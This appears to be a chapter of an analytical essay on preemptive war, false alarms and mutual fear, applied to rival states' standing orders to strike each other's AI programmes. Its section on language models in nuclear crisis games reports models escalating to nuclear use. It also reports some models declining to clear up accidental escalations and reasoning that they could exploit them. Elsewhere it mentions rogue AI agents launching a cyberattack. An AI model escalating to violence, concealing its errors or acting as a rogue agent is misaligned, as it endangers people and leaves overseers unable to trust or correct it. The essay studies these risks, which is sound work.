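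Other scholars think fear of being attacked first played little part in the outbreak of war in 1914. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one and that Russia and France mobilised because they correctly expected a German attack. If so, the order of the mobilisations matters much less. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory*, also denies that German leaders lost control of events or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. On this view, 1914 resembles the case in Schelling's first model where one side is so likely to attack that the other attacks in self-defence, and mutual suspicion would have added little to the likelihood of war.

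The war plans shortened the time for bargaining and made hesitation seem dangerous, but ministers in Vienna, St Petersburg, Paris and Berlin still made a decision at each step. Bethmann could still change his mind on the night of 29 July, although by then it was too late. Under A's order, a chancellor in his position would have had to cancel an attack that was already under way.

### How often does fear of attack start a war?

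The political scientist Dan Reiter tested the general claim in "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995). He examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. That is about 4% of the total, or 3% if Lieber is right about 1914.

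Reiter thinks preemptive wars are rare largely because a government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies and domestic support. French leaders in 1914 were so anxious to avoid this that they were satisfied when Germany declared war on France, as President Raymond Poincaré recorded. In October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israeli prime minister Golda Meir refused her chief of staff's request for a preemptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American help.

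Another reason, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, is that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from fighting. In the earlier dispute over something worth 100, each side loses 10 by going to war, whoever wins. If the side that strikes first has a 55% chance of winning, each can expect 45 from attacking, and both would prefer any division that gives them at least that. At 60%, each can expect 50, so only an even split satisfies both, and above 60% no division does. If each side lost only 2 in a contest of sabotage, the limit would be 52%. Full-scale wars may therefore be a poor guide to how often states would preempt with weapons that bring smaller losses.

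Reiter counted only wars, which leaves out every crisis that ended peacefully. Three wars would mean that intense mutual fear led to war 30% of the time if it arose in ten crises over those years, but only 1% of the time if it arose in 300. His count shows that most wars have other causes, but A's president can't use it to judge how dangerous a frightened rival is. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found only mixed support for the claim that wars are more common when attackers have the advantage.

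Egypt and Israel feared each other in 1967. A false report helped start the crisis that May, when the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up reservists whom its economy could not spare for long. Aircraft parked on open airfields gave a large advantage to whoever struck first. Egyptian commanders planned an air attack for late May, but Nasser cancelled it under American and Soviet pressure. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours. Menachem Begin, a minister at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai had not proved that Nasser was about to attack.

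### Launch on warning

Nuclear missiles cut the time leaders had to decide from days to minutes. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and an attack could destroy missiles in fixed silos before they were fired. Both states therefore prepared to *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Leaders still had to decide whether to fire, but this option carried the risk of false alarms described in Schelling's warning model.

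On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and within minutes traced the warning to a training program running on the live system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and officers activated the case from which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had notified Russia beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

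In each case, people could quickly check the warning against independent evidence. If the missiles did not appear on a second set of sensors, they probably did not exist. A's analysts would have no equally direct way to check a report that machines had taken over B's research.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

A Soviet system called Perimeter went further towards a fixed response. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article by former American missile officer Bruce Blair (1993), the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if a surprise attack killed the top commanders. American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984, in which two Soviet missiles launched forty minutes apart. Blair explained that the first missile carried a transmitter instead of a warhead, and its signal ordered the second to launch.

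The National Interest's *Dead Hand* cites an account in which Perimeter stayed half-dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. Later descriptions, based largely on interviews with former Soviet officers, add that sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system had to lose contact with the general staff. Authority to launch then passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. If these accounts are right, the system transferred launch authority automatically, but the officers still had to decide whether to launch.

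Much of this account rests on the memories of people who worked on Perimeter, and Russia has never published the details. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in an interview reported by the website Russian Defense Policy that the system still works and that engineers have improved it. He added that it could launch only the missiles that survived an enemy's first strike, which might be few.

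Requiring several conditions makes a false trigger much less likely. If A's order required two independent signs, each wrong in 2% of months, both would be wrong in the same month 0.04% of the time. The chance of a mistaken attack within two years would fall from 38% to about 1%. Perimeter's conditions were also physical events that had already happened. A could not wait for a comparable event, because its order is meant to act before B's breakthrough does any harm.

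The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred an American attack. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to give a leader less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, since he knew that retaliation would follow even if he died. Although Perimeter was an automated response, it may therefore have supported a ride-out posture, in which a state absorbs an attack before retaliating. A's order would not help its president wait.

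### The war scare of November 1983

The best-known nuclear scare of the 1980s came in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports that, according to intercepted signals, the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* adds that Soviet air traffic stopped during the exercise and that the alert ended when the exercise did.

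Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) explains that American officers would normally have answered such an alert with similar steps, partly to show that they were watching. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the reports and advised against responding in kind. In Schelling's terms, he reduced the American reaction slope to zero, so a spiral could not start. Perroots would have had no choice if an order had required a matching alert.

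Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. In 1990, a board that advised the president on intelligence and had access to secret American records concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It found that the officers who held back had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid. The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute in Washington that obtained the board's report, considers it the strongest evidence that the danger was real. A CIA review in 1984 had played down the danger, though the agency later admitted intelligence failures and the possibility of "serious escalatory consequences".

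Soviet documents support part of this account. History News Network reports that they show senior figures in the intelligence services, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". In "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), the historian Simon Miles drew the opposite conclusion from Warsaw Pact archives, finding that observers there had watched the exercise calmly and that the Soviet programme for detecting signs of a surprise attack was not yet working properly.

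Some of the evidence remains hard to obtain. The US State Department published Perroots's account in an official history and later removed fifteen pages on Able Archer, which the National Security Archive has republished in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*. The alert is well documented, but the documents do not show whether the people who ordered it expected an attack or were taking a precaution. Even a precaution could have been dangerous if American officers had responded with a matching alert and Soviet officers had mistaken that for preparation to attack.

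### What the absence of nuclear war proves

These alarms did not lead to war, partly because leaders were free to doubt them. Launching on a false warning would have started a war that could destroy their own country, so officers had a strong reason to keep checking. Fear of such a war would restrain A's officers less if they were responding with a cyberattack they expected to stay limited.

The record is weaker evidence of how large the risk was. The calculation below uses five alarms: the training program of 1979, the faulty chip of 1980, the alarm Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983, Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket. It gives the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all five if each had independently carried the same risk.

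| Risk of war at each alarm | Chance of surviving all five |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

Five escapes are good evidence against a 45% risk each time, but they do little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk. The record is also biased by survival, because if a large nuclear war left nobody to study it, every historian would find a record without one, however large the risk had been. Secrecy adds another bias, because the public may never hear about alarms that officers quickly dismissed.

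In 1979 several independent sensors contradicted a false warning of attack within minutes, so the error was still far from causing a launch. In 1983 the United States did not match a Soviet alert because one officer advised against it, though other safeguards would have remained if he had advised differently. In none of the alarms did both sides have orders that required them to respond.

### Troop trains and training runs

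A military mobilisation is easy to recognise because it begins with an order and fills the railways with soldiers. In 1914, red posters also went up in the streets, and German officials took about nineteen hours to confirm the Russian order and respond. A missile launch is even clearer, because satellites can detect the heat of the engines. AI research advances in small, partly hidden steps, with no single event that is as easy to recognise.

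This slower pace could give governments more time to talk than they had in July 1914, but it also removes the common reference point that Russia's mobilization order provided. Germany's civilian leaders waited for that order partly because they wanted Russia to look like the aggressor. B's government might never issue an order that A could wait for.

The preliminary measures of 25–29 July are a closer parallel. They were many small steps, some secret, that could be either precautions or the start of an attack. French and Russian officials exaggerated the German measures they detected and took more of their own. German generals pressed for action as reports of the Russian preparations came in. An army could still stop at that stage and send its men home. A laboratory could also halt its research, but its staff would keep what they had learned, so A might still fear B after B had stopped.

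## What do laboratory games and crisis exercises show?

In a laboratory, researchers can test whether players strike out of fear by taking away one player's ability to attack and counting how many opponents still strike. Historians have to work out a government's motive from diaries and telegrams.

### The red button

In the *preemptive strike game*, two players who know nothing about each other sit at computers, each with a red button on the screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both receive the highest possible payoff. If one does, that player loses a small amount, while the other loses much more and can no longer press. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the research, each player got 1,500 points if nobody attacked. If one attacked, the attacker lost 100 points and the victim lost 1,000.

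In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) introduced a game in which players can attack each other by pressing a button. Pressing it never earns anything, so a player who cares only about points would press it only to avoid being attacked. They found that the mere possibility of an attack led a significant proportion of players to strike. The website Hey Sigmund reports that most did.

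Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* calls waiting "clearly a better choice", but that depends on p, the chance that the other player attacks. Waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000p. A player who attacks and always strikes first gets 1,400, so waiting is better only if p is below 10%. If both players are equally likely to strike first when both try to attack, the limit rises to about 18%. Both limits are low because a player loses only 100 by attacking needlessly but 1,000 by being attacked.

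A later replication, *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, measured how much the threat of being attacked matters. 57% of players pressed the button when the other player could also attack, compared with 32% when the other player could not. The groups had 69 and 71 people, so the difference, 24 points before rounding, could plausibly be as small as 8 or as large as 40.

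The 32% gave up points to hurt someone who could not hurt them. They may have been spiteful, curious or confused, but in Schelling's first model they would all count towards P, the chance that a side attacks when it should not. With the payoffs above, a P of 32% is well over the limit, so two players who knew it should both attack. Yet 43% waited, even though against opponents who attack 57% of the time, waiting earns about 935 points on average and rushing for the button about 1,150.

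Schelling's threshold therefore explains why attacking could be sensible, but not why only some players attacked. Ellsberg's version fits better because each of his players acts on a private estimate of the danger. Schelling's equations for nervousness could also produce the result if each player's chance of attacking rose by 43% of the chance they saw of the other attacking. But the players decided once, within seconds, and could not watch each other grow nervous, so the experiment cannot show a spiral of fear developing.

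*Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* provides some evidence for the bodily side of Schelling's theory. Players given the hormone vasopressin attacked more often than players given saline. Each player started with 3,000 yen, about $27, and had 15 seconds in which they could pay 700 yen to attack. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defense". Leaders in a real crisis would hear those words constantly and have far more to lose, which could make them either more frightened or more careful.

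### What happens when players can protect themselves

In a second game, the replication added a blue button that players could use to protect themselves without attacking.

| Choice | Other player could attack | Other player could not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Red button only** | | |
| Attack | 57% | 32% |
| Wait | 43% | 68% |
| **Red and blue buttons** | | |
| Attack | 13% | 17% |
| Protect oneself | 46% | 11% |
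| Wait | 41% | 72% |

When players could protect themselves, they were no more likely to attack someone who could attack them than someone who could not. The threat still affected them, but most of those who reacted chose protection.

The right-hand column suggests that the laboratory setting caused some of the original attacks. Among players who faced no danger, 28% pressed one of the two buttons, close to the 32% who pressed the red button when it was the only one. Some people may press whatever button is on the screen, and we could learn little about governments from their behavior.

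In *War or Peace?*, most players who had pressed the red button switched to the blue one when they could, whether they were American, Chinese or Japanese. Only 15% of the 106 Chinese players kept to the red button against a Japanese opponent, and 24% of the 99 Japanese players against a Chinese one. Both groups were more likely to keep attacking each other than to keep attacking Americans. National rivalry therefore had some effect, unlike arbitrary group labels. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports a game with 176 players in which fear led to attacks, spite did not, and the opponent's group made no difference.

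Under MAIM, states are meant to leave their AI programmes open to sabotage, which in this game would mean removing the blue button. But the game does not include an AI breakthrough. Pressing the blue button makes a player safer without making them more dangerous, whereas a state that shields its laboratories from attack may also be protecting a bid for dominance.

### Groups, repeated play and shifts in power

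Governments decide in groups, and groups can behave differently from individuals. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had single players and three-person groups face each other in every combination. Attacks were most common when a group faced one person. They had expected the most attacks against groups, since earlier work had found that people fear groups more than individuals. They discuss an imbalance in how effective the two sides' attacks were as a possible reason. The result does not support the idea, from Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, that unequal strength could make peace easier.

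The way a group is organised may also affect whether it strikes first. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports three experiments. In the first, people facing a potential threat from another group felt intense fear but did not change their behaviour. The other two added features of real groups, punishment in one and leadership in the other, and the threat then led to more preemptive attacks. A cabinet has leaders and can punish its members, so the game between isolated strangers may understate a cabinet's readiness to strike.

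The experiment in Abbink and de Haan (2014), *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, more closely resembled a long rivalry. Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, was limited to much lower earnings afterwards and could not strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it from each other. Mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

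The players therefore feared a danger that barely existed. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model better than Schelling's first model, because the players had to guess what their opponents wanted. The absence of nastiness is hard to reconcile with the 32% who attacked harmless opponents in the replication. One difference between the experiments is that pressing the red button took a fixed sum from a stranger in a game lasting seconds, while deactivation wiped out everything the opponent had earned.

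All of these games concern preemption. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tests prevention, the motive behind A's standing order, in a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, a rising power offers a division and a declining power accepts it or fights. Between the stages, the rising power becomes more likely to win a fight. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising power could bind itself to a promise. They also fought less when they could talk or met repeatedly.

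Fearon and Powell's explanation of war predicts this result. But the experimenter enforced the promises in the laboratory, so the result cannot show how B could make a binding promise to A.

In each of these games, players decided during play whether to attack, so none reproduces paired commitments. A closer test would have each player set, before the first round, a threshold for the other's earnings that would automatically trigger an attack. The experimenter could add errors to the reported earnings to cause false alarms, and let players change their thresholds between games. That would show whether people lower their thresholds in response to each other, as A and B might at their annual reviews.

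### American officials for two hours

Since at least 2025, RAND has run crisis exercises called "Day After AGI". In each two-hour exercise, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. According to Rich Girven of RAND, policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders had taken part in 52 runs of nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run.

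The scenario closest to paired commitments is "Two Moonshots", which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes based on six runs. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help.

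Either report could have triggered an order, one American and the other Chinese. The players discussed whether China's timetable and the company's claim were believable, and wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation to help American laboratories.

Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China more seriously. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up, while those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding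 with Beijing.

Predd and colleagues' key takeaways refer only to "actions to counter China's AI progress" and don't mention missile strikes or sabotage. They therefore don't support the idea that officials would readily attack a laboratory, though they also don't show that players ruled it out. The players' disagreements are more useful evidence. If experienced people with the same briefing want such different things, Chinese officials would find it hard to predict which view would prevail in Washington. Such uncertainty about a rival's preferences starts the contagion in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

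In a second RAND scenario, "Robot Insurgency", rogue AI agents rather than a government carried out a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of the scenario. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. They wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly and a detailed response plan in place before any such crisis.

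Meeting all those wishes would require a plan with several possible responses and a decision about which to use. A standing order with one response would remove that decision. If A's order treated any large intrusion as B's work, rogue agents could trigger an attack on B that the same officials would have rejected if they had known the source of the intrusion.

Players in these exercises know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they may try out ideas they would never put to a president. They also advised only the American side, with no opposing team to respond to them. The exercises therefore show what might make Americans want to act against a Chinese programme, but not how two frightened governments would affect each other.

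### Language models in a nuclear crisis

If AI systems ran or advised on a response, how readily they escalate would matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, including three in which a model faced a copy of itself.

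In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally going further than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

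At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had chosen. Threats seldom made the opponent back down. The other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18% after actual nuclear use.

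The rules rewarded escalation, so these figures don't measure how the models weigh peace against war. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A strategic nuclear threat had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a tactical weapon. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", but under this scoring a model that made concessions could expect to lose territory.

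In one scenario about the fear of a first strike, Payne told a model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch within hours, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". Gemini chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn of one such game. In Schelling's terms, Payne's prompt had already set the first-strike advantage and the expected chance of attack very high, so striking was the obvious answer and fear did not have to build up between the players.

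Claude's response to the same scenario is therefore more surprising. In a game against Gemini, it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another scenario, against a copy of itself, Claude also recognised a dangerous spiral but still chose several nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would encourage every rival.

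GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It was usually restrained when there was no deadline and lost every such game against the other models, but when there was a deadline it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. In one game against Gemini, it held back until turn 19 of 20, then launched a nuclear campaign just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional forces. An accident turned the campaign into full nuclear war. A government that relied on a rival system's record of restraint could likewise fail to anticipate escalation.

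Two features of the games limit how directly this result applies to A's 72-hour order. First, the scenarios with deadlines also described greater dangers, such as the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the games therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Second, the games ended at the deadline, so nobody could retaliate for an attack on the last turn, whereas B will still have its missiles after A's 72 hours run out. The parallel is closer if leaders think a rival's breakthrough would end the contest for good, because they might then treat the days before it as their last turn.

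The accidents resemble false triggers more closely. If each side has a 10% chance of an accident per turn, there is an 88% chance of at least one in ten turns, and in Payne's tournament 86% of games had one. Models did not always try to clear up the mistake, and some reasoned that an accidental escalation made them look unpredictable and that they could exploit it. An incident channel between two governments would not help much if the side that made the error chose not to report it.

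Payne also found that believable threats did not guarantee peace. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side believed the other, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns. This is weak evidence that credibility makes things worse when both sides are aggressive, because each pairing met only once, and in different scenarios. Claude never chose full nuclear war in the 14 times it played a side, but that sample is also small. A model with a 10% chance of choosing it each time would still have a 23% chance of never choosing it.

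The models may not behave as people would. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers described the crisis. Rivera and colleagues found that same year that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. These results are reasons to worry about taking a model's advice, but they are weak evidence of what a human president would do.

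Some tendencies may last from one generation of models to the next. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents exploited them, while Google's were ruthless. GPT-5.2 later showed similar restraint in the games without deadlines. But Payne expected newer versions to replace the 2026 models soon and warned that they might behave differently. A government that let a model recommend or carry out its response would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model. The tests would also have to include deadlines, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safe without them.

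## What would make paired commitments less likely to end in an attack?

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained until it faced a deadline. Schelling worried about how haste would affect human leaders. He wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is most dangerous when leaders think they will lose badly by waiting, so Schelling looked for ways to make waiting safe.

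### Schelling's remedies

Schelling's two rivals could not verify an agreement to make their warning systems less sensitive, because inspectors who can count radars still cannot see how a general will interpret them. In the last pages of *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, he added that a fair agreement might also have to account for each side's chance of attacking unprovoked, which governments do not like to admit.

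He therefore returned to remedies that an inspector can see: limits on a state's own ability to launch a surprise attack, and better warning equipment for its rival. But better equipment is not always safer, because the owner of a system that gives fewer false alarms at any given sensitivity may choose a higher sensitivity, which brings the false alarms back.

Abolishing all warning systems would be easy to inspect, but if a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, both sides would then attack at once. In the earlier example, a successful surprise attack was worth twice as much as peace (h = 2), and each side had a 5% chance of attacking unprovoked. Peace between those rivals requires warning systems that catch more than 52.5% of attacks, and somewhat more once false alarms are included, so they would have to accept some false alarms.

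In the next chapter of his 1960 book, Schelling discussed retaliatory forces, using the example of two gunmen in the Old West. Each could kill the other, but whoever shot first would probably live, so each had a reason to hurry. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling wanted both sides' nuclear forces to be able to survive an attack and retaliate, and thought the United States should be glad if the Soviet Union had missile submarines that nobody could find. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) compared the result to an exchange of hostages and argued that a state could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemy.

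More weapons can make such a standoff safer. Suppose a state can deter an attack only if 100 of its missiles would survive it, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the state's missiles.

| Missiles on the defending side | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 |
| 400 | more than 800 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 |

When arsenals are small, a state may be able to disarm its rival by hiding a few hundred extra missiles, but it would have to hide thousands if arsenals were large.

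A state can protect its forces by getting them off the ground before an attack lands, but then it has to act on every serious warning or risk losing them. Schelling preferred forces that could survive without warning, because a state that has them can wait for better evidence. A rival that knows this has less reason to fear a hasty attack, so it can wait too.

### Carrying the remedies over to AI

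A could limit surprise from the bombers it keeps in reserve by basing them so far away that B would see them coming. It has no similar option for its cyber tools, because to prove that it had given up secret access to B's networks, A would have to show how it got in, and B would still wonder whether A had another way in.

B needs warning both of an attack by A and of a breakthrough in A's laboratory. To help B detect a cyberattack, A would have to tell B's engineers which flaws to repair, and A could then no longer use those flaws in its response. Helping B watch A's laboratory is easier, because A could publish its electricity readings and let inspectors count its chips. This should make B less likely to attack over a breakthrough that hasn't happened. But Schelling's caution also applies here, because B's government might use the better data to set its threshold for attack at an earlier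 and less certain sign of a breakthrough.

A and B could cancel their orders and stop watching each other's laboratories, which would be the AI counterpart of abolishing warning systems. This would end false triggers. But if B expects to gain 10 from an undetected crossing, as in the earlier example, it will cross once A stops watching. The agreement could hold only if both governments thought a breakthrough would leave them worse off than mutual restraint. Stopping would seem most dangerous to the leaders who believe most firmly that a breakthrough brings a decisive advantage.

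Protecting the response forces looks more promising, because A could then lengthen its 72-hour deadline without fear of losing the ability to respond. Schelling's arithmetic about missiles assumes that each attacking missile succeeds or fails independently, but A's cyber units may all run the same software. If B has an 80% chance of disabling each of four units independently, it has a 41% chance of disabling them all. If one flaw exposes all four, the chance is 80%, which is above the 75% that made it worthwhile for B to disable the response and then cross. Running different software on each of the four units would therefore protect A more than having forty units that all run the same software.

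An alarm can leave both sides in danger even if nobody attacks. Each may have put its forces on special alert, which neither can sustain for long because crews tire and aircraft need fuel, but whichever side stands down first is exposed to attack. Schelling wanted governments to plan in advance how they would stand down together, and to keep inspectors on call to watch them do it. He suggested that inspectors sent to monitor a nuclear test ban could also serve in a crisis.

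Inspectors normally look for signs of cheating and presume innocence if they find none, which takes months. In a crisis, an innocent government facing attack within hours would have to show what it is doing. Schelling imagined bombers parading in front of the rival's radar to prove where they were. Similarly, if A's analysts reported a crossing, B might cut the power to its main data centres by 90% while foreign engineers watched the meters. Little research could continue there, and B would lose only a few days of computing. The meters would not rule out research at a secret data centre elsewhere. The engineers would also have to be in the country already, since 72 hours leaves no time to negotiate their visas.

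### Riding out the rival's breakthrough

These remedies make an attack less likely while A still intends to stop B's breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller instead propose that the United States prepare to live through a breakthrough. They think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their ride-out strategy would make the American AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as these evolve, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would then still have options however AGI arrived.

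Resilience would replace A's standing order. In the example of the closing window, B's breakthrough would do A 50 units of harm, and striking was better than doing nothing if A put the probability of a breakthrough above 34%. If better defences reduced the harm to 20 units, that threshold would rise to 86%. If they reduced it to 17, A would lose more by striking than by doing nothing, even if the breakthrough were certain.

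The calculation assumes that A can prepare for harm from a technology that does not yet exist. If B's AI could find A's submarines, spare data centres would not help much. B might also misread the preparations, because a system built to defeat B's new weapons could help A in an attack. But unlike any trigger, a ride-out posture does not depend on knowing when B has crossed a line, so A's mistakes about B's laboratory would cost A money instead of starting a war.

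Mazarr builds a similar idea into a strategy for two states, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one state control over the rest. On this view the larger danger is a series of separate threats, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with AI or a system escaping control, and states cannot remove those by attacking each other's laboratories. His strategy has four elements:

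- **Restraint and reassurance.** Both states formally promise not to attack the other's AI programme, explain their military posture openly and work together against shared dangers.
- **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and about who is behind any attack.
- **Keeping pace.** It invests enough in developing and applying AI that it never falls decisively behind.
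- **Resilience.** It disperses, hides and defends its AI infrastructure, strengthens cybersecurity and prepares society to function during disruption.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important safeguard. He argues that MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence because it rests on a standing threat to attack first rather than on each side's ability to retaliate.

A Chinese official could find reasons to doubt each part of the strategy. Mazarr himself writes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. The spying needed for good intelligence looks much like preparation for sabotage, and an investment programme meant to keep pace looks like an attempt to win. Hidden data centres make it harder for China to check that the United States is not close to a breakthrough. The strategy also depends on progress being slow and uneven, and Mazarr accepts that a single sharp threshold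 could change both governments' calculations. He also accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts in this situation.

### Can a state prove that it would hold back?

If A trusted B not to misuse a decisive advantage, A would have less reason to threaten B's laboratory. Patell and Guest set out measures the United States could use to persuade its rivals that it would not misuse such an advantage. The United States could begin some of these measures soon, but Patell and Guest call the last three in the table speculative.

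| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Officials keep explaining their aims | Talk is cheap and says little about a future government |
| Respect for sovereignty written into the rules for AI systems | The systems refuse to help overthrow a foreign state | Developers cannot make refusals reliable, and someone could retrain a model or build another in secret |
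| Officials with a record of restraint | They would be reluctant to order an attack | They may change their minds, or a president may replace them |
| Stronger oversight of secret weapons programmes, first strikes and covert action | Congress has a chance to object | A quick attack without soldiers might escape the legal definition, and new rules could suggest that new weapons are near |
| AI chips kept in another country | The host destroys or keeps them if the United States attacks | A state made rich by AI could do without them or take them by force |
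| Weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | They are useless for a first strike | The rest of the arsenal may have no such limit, and either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic shutdown of a state's own military systems if it strikes first | The attacker disables itself | It could build systems outside the scheme, and a false report could disarm it |

Patell and Guest distinguish between losses that a state bears whatever it does later and losses that it bears only if it breaks its word. A state cannot show that it is harmless by accepting the first kind, however large. As an invented example, suppose B would lose 30 if A attacked now, and an aggressive B expects to gain 45 later by dominating A. A harmless B would accept a loss of up to 30 to look harmless, but an aggressive B would accept up to 75, because an attack would also deprive it of the later gain. Only a penalty for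 actually dominating A can deter an aggressive B.

Even a convincing promise from today's government may not last. In Patell and Guest's model, state A refrains from attacking state B only if the chance that B turns aggressive is below c/V, where c is A's loss from a preventive war and V is its loss from being dominated by B. If c is 12 and V is 50, the limit is 24%. If B holds elections every four years and each has a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the total chance is 19% after two elections and 27% after three. A might therefore trust a promise that had to last eight years but not one that had to last twelve.

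Patell and Guest think that several weak measures together could be enough, since a rival may be unsure of the danger and may need reassurance only until it catches up. But they write about American promises and leave open how two states could jointly restrain themselves. Their measures also address only A's fear of what B would do with a breakthrough. A would still have to fear B's standing order, which B could withdraw without any new technology.

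The weapons in the table come close to solving Schelling's problem of inspection, since they would build a limit into the equipment instead of leaving it as a rule for decisions. A weapon that shuts itself off outside certain borders only has to track its own location, whereas one that must recognise an enemy attack needs complicated software, which each side would try to deceive. Patell and Guest think governments might find the location limit easier to agree on and check, although each would still have to make sure that the other was not building unrestricted weapons.

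### Changing the orders

If A and B keep their orders, they can still change what happens after a report of a crossing. Schelling saw that a rival that expects a measured response may decide that starting a war is less risky. He thought this argument against caution was valid but not conclusive, because a rival that might attack out of nervousness is safer if it expects its opponent to respond carefully.

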